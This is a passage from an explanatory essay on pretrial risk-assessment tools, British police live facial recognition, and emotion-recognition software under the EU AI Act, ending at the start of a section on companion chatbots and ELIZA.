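Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in an earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change how often they misjudged who would reoffend. The PSA was also more likely than the judges there to recommend cash bail unnecessarily, whereas in Utah the judges were harsher than the tool. The difference may come partly from the local rules that turn scores into recommendations.

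Judges' use of risk tools can also change over time. Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes research showing that judges at first changed their sentences in response, but later relied on it less. When they departed from its advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Following the advice strictly would have sent fewer people to prison, but would have led to slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for young defendants. Courts keep human discretion as a safeguard against bad software, but it can also bring back the biases that the software was supposed to reduce.

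### How much jail is one crime worth?

Courts can compare a formula with a judge without deciding how much risk justifies jailing someone. American constitutional law allows pretrial detention when the public's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but does not specify how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to weigh them by asking people to imagine being both the person jailed and the victim of a crime. A typical question was whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be robbed. This avoids putting a dollar value on either harm, which would be misleading because a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

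The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

In a study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offense. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, jailing them does 40 times as much harm as it prevents. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention under the law's standard.

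Their figure counts only offenses that led to an arrest. But even if police made an arrest for just one violent offense in ten, the true risk would be about 25%, and the court would have to jail four people to prevent one violent offense. A better algorithm would help, though perhaps not enough. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants in the New York study, 4.8% of those released committed murder, rape or robbery. Preventing one of these crimes would mean jailing about 21 people until their trials. Some of these crimes are much worse than an assault, so the survey answers are not enough to determine whether jailing that many people would be worth it.

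The method's inventors acknowledge other limits in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. People may not be able to imagine jail or a violent attack accurately. The survey also leaves out effects on families and neighborhoods, and it does not address detention to stop people from fleeing. But the gap between 40 and one is so wide that moderate errors in the answers would not close it.

### Accurate forecasts and preventive detention

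If courts are going to jail people based on forecasts anyway, the quality of those forecasts matters a great deal. A tool that let a city jail 41.9% fewer people without more crime would spare thousands of people from harm, and the injustice of the remaining detentions would be a poor reason to reject it. Scores also make forecasts easier to criticize. Stevenson and Mayson could calculate that 40 people would go to jail to prevent one violent offense only because researchers had published the rearrest rate for the highest COMPAS group, and nobody can do the same calculation for a judge's feeling that someone is dangerous.

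This argument supports using a good tool in place of a bad judge, but it assumes that a forecast can justify jail. Better accuracy would weaken Stevenson and Mayson's objection, which is about how many harmless people the state jails to stop one crime. If a court knew for certain who would commit a serious assault within a month, each month of detention would prevent one assault, and the median respondent in their survey would consider the month in jail about as harmful as the assault.

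The objection to precrime would remain even then, because the court would still be jailing people for something they had not done. Baughman (2024) similarly argues in *Taming Dangerousness* that debates focused on how dangerous defendants are have led people to treat detention as the default, when they should start from the right to liberty before trial.

Rejecting all preventive detention would also do harm, because some of the people released would commit serious crimes that a court could have prevented. Stevenson and Mayson point out that governments also detain people to prevent harm in other settings, such as quarantine and the commitment of people with severe mental illness. It is hard, they argue, to imagine governing without that power. They want legislatures to specify how likely someone must be to commit a crime, which crimes count, and over what period, before a court can jail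 them. An engineer can estimate that likelihood, but lawmakers have to decide whether there should be a threshold and where to set it.

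## Live facial recognition by British police

British police use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in passing crowds. Early critics complained mostly that face-matching software made mistakes, especially about women and Black people. Better software has weakened that objection, much as better forecasts might weaken an objection to pretrial detention. The software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses today raises very few false alarms, and British forces now use the technology much more widely.

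### From a face to an alert

Before a deployment, officers put together a watchlist of photographs of people they want to find. Software measures the facial features in each photograph and records them as a set of numbers, called a template. Cameras, often on a van, then film a stretch of street. The software makes a template of each passing face and scores how similar it is to each template on the watchlist. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert, and trained officers look at the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person.

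Under the Met's policy, an alert alone should not be enough to justify an arrest, search or detention. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the officers' screen. The Met normally deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the footage within 31 days, according to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the policy.

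A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police use. The figures below come from its report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

| Threshold | Listed people the software found | False alerts with 18,000 images on the watchlist |
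|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 faces |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | None in the test |

The length of the watchlist matters too, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If the chance that two strangers' pictures match is *f*, the chance that a passer-by matches at least one of *N* pictures is

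1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

as long as the result is small. At a threshold of 55, *f* is about one in 100 million. With 1,800 images instead of 18,000, the false alert rate therefore falls to about 1 in 57,000.

### The complaint about bias

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence of bias in face software. It tested three companies' products for guessing whether a face is male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This is a different task from police face recognition, though campaigners often cite the study against it. Software that guesses a person's sex does not compare the face with anyone else's, so its error rates do not measure how often a matching system would confuse two people.

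In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of 189 matching algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. When the algorithms searched a large database, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no difference between groups. NIST has kept testing new products, and the best ones now miss very few people when the photographs are good. Differences between groups in false match rates have been more persistent, and they vary so much between products that a police force needs results for its own software and threshold.

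The Court of Appeal made a related demand in 2020, when it ruled for Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had sued South Wales Police. He believed the force's cameras had captured his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. One of the court's three grounds was that the force had not done enough to guard against racial and sex bias, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*.

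NPL has since tested two products on the same footage. In 2022, 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. For the Corsight test, NPL searched for them in a watchlist that included their pictures and about 180,000 custody photographs. It also searched a list without their pictures to see how often the software mistook them for somebody else. A list this long made errors easier to observe, and NPL then scaled the results down to lists of a realistic length.

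At a threshold of 55, the software found 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, with the other groups in between, but these differences were not statistically significant. The false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 is based on only seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. NPL's percentages for each group imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software mistook for someone else on half of her walks. The other two came from a Black man and an Asian man.

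NPL calls the software equitable at this threshold, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial difference in false alerts. The difference was clear at lower thresholds, where there were more errors to compare. At a threshold of 50, with 18,000 images, about 1 in 375 Black women would set off a false alert, while no white volunteer set one off. National police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. The high threshold therefore seems to make biased errors rare, but the remaining errors may still fall unevenly across groups.

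Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after a deployment in August 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Britain's data protection regulator later revealed in an audit that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks. The force had also justified its settings with NPL's results for a different company's product, but it is unclear whether this contributed to the pause.

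University of Cambridge researchers had tested the Essex system with paid actors during the first half of 2025. At the same threshold of 55, it correctly identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, far below NPL's 89%. Incorrect identifications were extremely rare. The system was more likely to correctly identify men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. This disparity differs from the one critics originally feared, because nobody in this comparison was mistaken for someone else. If the same thing happens with real suspects, a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walks past the same camera.

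Test conditions may explain part of the gap between the two tests. NPL's volunteers walked past the cameras on bright days and were told not to look down at their phones, and the software had photographs of them taken the same day. Essex Police was using the system again by May 2026.

### Twelve false alerts in three million faces

The Met uses software from another company, NEC, whose scale differs from Corsight's. The Met's threshold was 0.6 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since late July 2024. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police report that more than three million faces passed their cameras in 2025, with 12 false alerts. The table shows how many false alerts there would have been at other rates.

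| Where the rate comes from | False alert rate | False alerts in three million faces |
|---|---|---|
| NPL test of Corsight, 18,000 images | 1 in 5,700 | 526 |
| NPL test of Corsight, 1,800 images | 1 in 57,000 | 53 |
| NPL test of NEC at 0.6, 10,000 images | 1 in 6,000 | 500 |
| Met deployments, January to early September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 90 |
| Met deployments, 2025 | 1 in 250,000 | 12 |

The Met's watchlists averaged about 15,500 people in the eight months from September 2024, so short lists cannot explain the low number. The higher threshold probably explains some of it. Street conditions may also contribute, because a blurred or turned-away face is unlikely to match anyone, including the right person. False alerts are also harder to count on the street. NPL knew who all its volunteers were, but if someone walks off before officers can check, nobody may learn whether the alert was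 wrong. Most of the false alerts in the Corsight test came from one volunteer, so a different group might have produced a very different rate.

The count of 12 false alerts also does not measure how many suspects the system missed. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that because police routinely delete watchlists, nobody can later check whether a deployment missed anyone. Deletion also protects the privacy of people on the lists, so police cannot simply keep everything to make audits easier.

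Even so, false alerts on this scale are a small problem given how many people were scanned. Officers did not approach four of the 12 people, and the Met says none of the alerts led to an arrest.

### What the police gain

The Met says the technology has led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. About a quarter were for violence against women and girls, and police charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. One woman arrested in Croydon, in south London, had been at large for over 20 years. The Met also cites support from 80% of Londoners and says it announces deployments and puts up signs.

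The first trial of static cameras was in Croydon, where the Met mounted them on street furniture such as lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that, by the Met's figures, crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and violence against women and girls by 21%.

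The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people the police are looking for. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of the cameras' effect, because other changes since the previous year may have contributed to it. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare Croydon with similar places nearby, as with the restaurant grades in Los Angeles. Police might also have arrested some of the 173 people without the cameras, though probably later. Oswald and colleagues ask whether officers would have achieved more by spending the same time differently, which can't be determined from arrest totals.

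### Checking everyone

If the software never made mistakes, police would not have stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker whose face it wrongly matched to his brother's in 2024. But the cameras would still have checked him and everyone else who passed, although the police had no reason to suspect them. In Croydon, there was one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed. Critics consider this kind of check wrong in itself, or at least think it dangerous for a government to be able to carry it out whenever it likes.

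Greater accuracy makes this objection more pressing. False alerts take up officers' time, which gives police a practical reason to scan fewer people, and greater accuracy removes that reason. Suppose each false alert takes two officers 15 minutes to resolve. At a rate of one false alert per 830 faces, scanning three million faces would waste about 1,800 hours of officers' time and anger some 3,600 people. At one per 250,000, it would waste six hours.

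Use has grown as false alerts have fallen. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, and at least seven more forces have been adopting the technology. The Met planned to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Better accuracy is one reason for this growth, along with tight police budgets and the arrests police can cite. The growth would be much harder to defend if the vans still produced hundreds of false alerts.

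The strongest reply is that being scanned does almost no harm to an innocent person. The software deletes the template within moments and no officer sees the face. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal held that the effect on such a person was negligible and did not become weightier because many others were affected in the same way. Few people object when an officer at a station who has memorized a few wanted faces looks at everyone who walks by.

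But an officer can remember perhaps a few dozen faces and gets tired, while the software can search for 15,000 people all day. Facial recognition may also do harm by keeping people away from protests and other public events. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the High Court that she had decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's coronation after the Met announced it would use facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival. If many people made the same choice, protests would be smaller even if the cameras misidentified no one. There seems to be little evidence of how common this is. However, the Met takes the concern seriously in its policy, under which a deployment is harder to justify the more people it affects.

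Notices let people like Carlo avoid the cameras, but people who pass them on the way to work have less choice. Carlo also said she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces, and that one officer had called this suspicious while accepting that it was legal. The court did not admit this evidence because it concerned police practice, and the case was about the written policy.

### What the High Court decided

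Thompson and Carlo challenged the Met's policy together. Police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge on his way home. His brother was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted they had the right man but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Ball reports that the stop lasted 30 minutes. The Met later paid him a settlement and replaced the policy that had been in force.

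The lawsuit then continued against the new policy, dated September 2024. The claimants argued that it gave officers so much freedom in choosing where to use the cameras that people could not foresee when they would be scanned. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", and similar requirements apply to restrictions on free expression and assembly. A policy fails this test if it allows officials to act arbitrarily.

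On April 21, 2026, the High Court rejected the challenge. The judges found that the policy limits why, where and against whom police may use the cameras. Under the policy, police may use them to protect major events and infrastructure, in crime hotspots, and in places where missing people are likely to be or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. A crime hotspot is a small area in the top quarter of its police district for crime rate or rise in crime. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion.

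The claimants had tried to show how little this restricts the police. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that the rules on hotspots and access routes could allow cameras in 85% of the Met's area, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots where it could physically place cameras covered 7.6% of London. The judges refused to rely on Utley's reports because the size of the area does not show whether officers choose places arbitrarily. On this reasoning, a policy could allow cameras across most of a city and still be lawful in this respect, as long as its rules were clear.

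The claimants did not raise the separate question of whether scanning most of a city would be proportionate. They also did not bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which had been part of the Bridges case. They accepted that the police may lawfully use the technology in some circumstances. The judges declined to consider the possible consequences of permanent cameras, including the system in Croydon, and stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of facial recognition.

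In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) describes the challenge as narrowly framed. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the ruling was defensible as strict public law but left campaigners with nowhere to take their broader concerns. He thought the Court of Appeal might have to consider the technology again.

False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of a watchlist, so adding thousands of people who are unlikely to be in the area produces more mistaken stops and few extra arrests. The judges wrote in the judgment that if a watchlist can find some people in an area, adding others with no connection to it makes no difference to the intrusion on innocent passers-by, but this is true only of the scan itself. At the Met's current error rate, the extra mistaken stops would affect only a handful of people a year,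 though a less accurate system could make them a serious problem.

### The planned law

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. On November 4, 2026, after a public consultation, the government promised one for England and Wales. The Home Office's news release and its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), also from the Home Office, describe most of the safeguards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports the requirement for sound science. Sorted by the kind of remedy they offer, they look like this:

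| Proposed safeguard | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| Independent tests for bias by age, sex and race | Engineering |
| Proper evaluation, based on sound science, with continuing review | Engineering |
| A watchdog that scrutinizes police use and advises ministers | Disclosure, to a reader with some power |
| Court injunctions against forces that break the rules | Enforcement of whatever the other rules require |
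| A rule that police use must be "intelligence led" and proportionate | A limit on purpose |
| Legal codes of practice for police and for businesses | Any of the three, depending on what they contain |

Only one of these clearly limits what police may use the technology for, and its strength depends on the wording. The Home Office says police will use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. With 15,000 names on a watchlist, that is true of almost any busy street in London. Bridges's lawyers had proposed a stricter rule, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people police were looking for would be there. Parliament could also limit how often police may scan the same place, or restrict watchlists to serious crimes. The Met's current policy allows watchlists to cover theft and immigration offenses.

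Restricting watchlists would protect minor offenders and slightly reduce false alerts, but the cameras would still scan just as many people. Limits on where and when police use the cameras matter more to someone who objects to the scanning itself.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of the technology, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (November 17, 2026). He called live facial recognition intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, and said that clear legislation could reduce the risks. But he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Bias tests cannot answer the first two questions, which determine how much scanning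 the law will allow.

Campaigners disagree about how much a good law could achieve. Liberty, a human rights group, welcomed the promise of legislation but said the safeguards should have come before the cameras. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for prohibiting most uses, as some places outside Britain have done. Supporters of the police can fairly answer that a ban would leave some dangerous people free, including people whom officers had failed to find for years.

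When Webster made his statement, the government had still not introduced the promised Police Reform Bill. On November 25, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including whether it delivers the benefits that forces expect (*New inquiry*, 2026). Two days later, the campaign group Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' phones, which lets them identify people on the spot. Limits on where police may set up cameras would do little to restrict this use, because an officer can carry a phone anywhere.

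## Software that claims to read emotions

When police software matches a face to a photograph, officers can check the match by confirming the person's identity. Software that infers emotions is much harder to check, because nobody keeps a record of what people feel. Companies have nevertheless used or tested it in hiring, surveillance, clinical diagnosis and market research, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The European Union's AI Act bans most uses of it at work and in education, but allows it elsewhere under conditions that include the two usual remedies, transparency rules and robust engineering.

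### Learning from labels

To build an emotion recognition system, developers collect photographs, videos or voice recordings and have people label each one with an emotion. A model then learns to predict which label people would give to a new example. One collection, MSP-Podcast, has 151,654 snippets of speech from 2,172 speakers. Its labels record how the speakers sounded to listeners, which may differ from how the speakers felt.

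Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of employees in video meetings. The employee is angry in 200 of them and scowls in 50 of those 200. In another 150 clips, the employee scowls because they are concentrating or squinting at the screen. The annotators label every scowl "angry" and everything else "not angry".

| | Angry | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Scowling, so annotators choose "angry" | 50 | 150 |
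| Not scowling, so annotators choose "not angry" | 150 | 650 |

The labels match the employees' feelings in 700 clips. Now suppose a model agrees with the labels in 950 clips. With only two labels to choose from, each of the 50 disagreements either corrects a wrong label or spoils a right one, so the model is right about the feelings in somewhere between 650 and 750 clips. In general, if the labels match feelings in a share *v* of cases and the model matches the labels in a share *a*, then

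v − (1 − a) ≤ accuracy about feelings ≤ v + (1 − a)

Engineers usually work on *a*. Even if they raised it to 100%, the model would be right about feelings in 70% of clips, and 150 of the 200 employees it called angry would not be angry. A program that never called anyone angry would be right 80% of the time. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that its model agrees with human judges 95% of the time. A bias audit like New York City's would not reveal the problem either if every group scowled equally often.

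### What a scowl reveals

How well the labels match feelings depends on how closely facial expressions follow emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the best-known review of that question, covers more than 1,000 published findings. It examines what it calls the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression. A scowl is a dependable sign of anger only if people scowl most times they are angry (reliability) and seldom scowl otherwise (specificity), and if both hold across situations and cultures (generalizability).

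Reliability was weak. An analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any emotion. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) reports that Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, put the figure for scowling in anger at about 25%. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, but this includes partial scowls.

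Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies recorded how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion. In the example above, researchers could therefore estimate a rough figure for the angry employees who scowl, but not for the 150 others.

Facial expressions depend a great deal on the situation. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled in the way researchers had considered a sign of genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way.

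Less is known about how culture affects facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. Researchers had mostly asked people there to interpret photographs. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to express fear. Of 27 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched that face to a story about fear.

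Many earlier experiments seemed to show that people everywhere recognize the same expressions, but those experiments usually made participants choose from a short list of emotion words. When researchers offered other options, participants often called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Developers who give their annotators a similar list are likely to get the same artificial agreement.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. Software can detect the movements, they wrote, but attempts to read feelings from the face alone may "entirely lack validity, no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms". In their view, faces do carry a lot of information, but its meaning depends heavily on the person and the context.

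### The case that emotions are readable

Some psychologists think this verdict is too harsh. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated the statistics and found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it. They judged the link unreliable, but a reply in the same journal, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It noted that the effects were as much as 1.5 times the average in social psychology, and argued that they would have been larger had the analysis not excluded some relevant studies.

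The two sides disagree partly about what the correlation should be used for. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, as a theory of universal expressions requires. But differences in feeling then account for only about 9% of the variation in expression (0.30 squared), which is far too little to tell an employer whether a particular person is angry.

Defenders of universal expressions explain the weak link by saying that people suppress or disguise their natural expressions to suit social rules. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* similarly suggests, in an evolutionary account, that whether an emotion has an expression depends on the costs and benefits of showing it. If these explanations are right, emotions may have natural signals, but software would still have trouble reading them in an office, where people have good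 reasons to hide their anger from a manager.

Developers can respond by adding more signals, such as voice, words, heart rate and context. Barrett and colleagues partly agree, and think researchers might recognize emotions much better by combining many weak clues about one person across many situations. Body signals alone do not solve the problem, since sweating, for example, can increase, decrease or stay the same when someone is angry. They propose research that would combine video with heart monitors, eye tracking, brain imaging and records of where people are and who is with them. An employer that wanted valid readings might therefore have to monitor its staff much more closely than a webcam allows.

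*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how much voice and words help software read emotions. It compared speakers' own reports with the predictions of models trained on listeners' labels. One of the two test sets had 273 unscripted monologues, each about two minutes long. After each monologue, the speaker rated how calm or excited and how negative or positive they felt. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

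When judging how calm or excited speakers were, an audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' labels but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. No model scored above 0.13 against those self-ratings. When judging how negative or positive speakers felt, the best model scored 0.35 against the self-ratings, the same as human listeners. The models judged speakers about as well as other people do, but neither was very accurate.

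They did much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. Working from transcripts, a small open language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.8 for negative versus positive feelings on the most personally significant monologues and roughly zero on the least significant. The result needs confirmation, because the same model had rated how significant each monologue was and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings by hand, but it is still good evidence that software can sometimes tell whether people feel good or bad. However, the model relied on people's words, and a job applicant eager to make a good impression may choose words that hide their feelings.

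The newest multimodal language models, which process video, sound and text together, may be better at this than any system in that study. Most benchmarks would not show such an improvement, because they treat human labels as the right answers. A model that correctly classified a smiling person as miserable would lose points if the annotators had labelled the person happy. *MME-Emotion* (2025), a benchmark for these models, asks them to choose the most prominent emotion "displayed" in a video from a list. That wording accurately describes what the test measures, but a buyer could easily take a high score as evidence that a model can identify what people feel.

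Other researchers are making the tests harder. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models handle speech with conflicting emotional cues, such as cheerful words in a flat voice. This can show whether a model relies more on tone or on words. Researchers would still have to ask the speakers which cue matches what they feel, and people do not always know or admit this.

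### A ban and a duty to inform

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, as Marassi (2025) notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Two days later, the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines on what the ban covers.

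According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines define the workplace as any physical or virtual space where people work, and also cover hiring and school admissions. They interpret the safety and medical exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use that exception to prevent theft or fraud. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

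The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior, such as their face, voice or way of typing. Outside work and education, the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk (Annex III, point 1(c)), and Article 50 requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. The table shows how these rules apply to some typical cases, including examples from CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

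| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An employer scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews | Banned |
| A call center infers its own agents' moods from their voices | Banned |
| A call center infers customers' moods from their voices | Allowed, with a duty to inform them and high-risk controls |
| An airline checks whether its pilots are tired | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
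| An employer infers moods from employees' written messages | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

The ban's exclusion of text looks odd next to El-Tawil and colleagues' results, in which transcripts were a better guide than voices to whether people felt good or bad. Covering faces and voices but not text makes sense if the ban is mainly meant to stop software that does not work. It makes less sense if the aim is to stop employers from learning what their staff feel, because text is one of the more promising ways to learn it.

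It is also unclear whether the AI Act's ban covers systems that infer intentions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions, so a system that used employees' faces in video calls to predict who was about to resign might fall outside the ban. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too.

In a call center, monitoring customers can be hard to separate from monitoring employees, because the same software may pick up both voices. The guidelines require that a system aimed at customers not track employees and that it have sufficient safeguards, but they give little detail about how to ensure this.

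### Dates and enforcement

The duty to inform took effect on August 2, 2026. The high-risk controls were due to start the same day, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026.

For 16 months, a shop that analyzes its customers' moods must tell them so, but does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight. It must still obey data protection law. Shoppers who dislike the analysis can go elsewhere if they see the notice in time. But the shop only has to disclose that the system is operating, not whether its scores reflect what customers feel.

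The high-risk controls will require an appropriate level of accuracy, which should help if regulators insist on evidence of what people actually feel. If regulators accept agreement with annotators instead, the model with the scowling employees could meet the requirement.

Breaking the ban also carries higher penalties than failing to inform people. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. The maximum for failing to inform people is €15 million or 3%, according to John (2026) in *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*.

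There seems to be no public case yet of a penalty for emotion recognition under the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the start of enforcement for prohibited practices only that summer. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator.

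In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation by using AI to analyze the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analyzing emotions. It also stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank, so their interests need separate consideration. The decision also covered customers, so this older privacy law can sometimes go further than the AI Act's ban.

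### If the software worked

In Recital 44, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lawmakers gave two kinds of reasons for the ban. The scientific reasons were limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had listed, in the same order. The other reason was that employers and schools have power over the people they would analyze, and this power, combined with the technology's intrusiveness, could lead to unfair treatment.

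If a system were always right about what people feel, whatever their culture and however well they hid it, the scientific reason for a ban would disappear, and a ban that depended on it would no longer make sense. The reason about power would become stronger, because greater accuracy would make the harm worse, as with the loan model that finds people who pay late. Today a manager can tell a cashier to smile at rude customers, but the cashier's opinion of the customers and the manager remains private. A perfect system would take that privacy away. Her employer could find out who resented a new shift rota before anyone had complained, and she could hardly refuse the analysis without risking her job.

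The scope of the ban also fits the argument about power better than the one about validity. Faces are no easier to read in a shop than in an office, so a rule based only on validity would cover both. It would also require evidence instead of banning a purpose, and would probably be strictest in medicine and safety, where mistakes can kill. The AI Act exempts those uses, although under the guidelines therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the imbalance of power the main reason for the ban.

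An employer could object that managers already judge their staff's moods by looking at them, and often get it wrong. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about courts, where judges and jurors look for remorse in defendants' faces. A ban on software that worked would prevent real benefits. Such software could replace some of these prejudiced impressions and warn people that they were heading for burnout. If only the employee saw the warning, most of the objection about power would no longer apply, but the guidelines still would not let an employer justify the tool as a medical use.

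At present the ban sacrifices little, because there is little evidence that the products can do what an employer would want. That makes the ban easy to justify now, but the argument from power would justify keeping most of it even if the science improved. Lawmakers could then add an exception for tools whose results only the employee can see.

The argument from power also applies to people the ban leaves out. Someone in a police interview or at a border usually has less freedom to refuse than an employee does, but the AI Act treats emotion recognition there as high-risk instead of banning it. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a general ban, with exceptions for well-specified uses such as health and research. California has been considering a workplace limit much like the EU's. In October 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reported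 on a proposed statewide ban that would also cover the collection of neural data, which comes from a person's nervous system.

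## Companion chatbots and the reminder that they are machines

Shoppers who are told that a store's cameras are reading their moods can leave. Several governments now require chatbots to give a similar notice, telling users that they are talking to a machine. But some of the first people to confide in a chatbot already knew it was a machine.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation by rearranging whatever a person typed. In its best-known script, it played a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword, applied the rule attached to it and swapped the pronouns, so "I am sad about my sister" might produce "How long have you been sad about your sister?" In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and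 soon asked him to leave the room.

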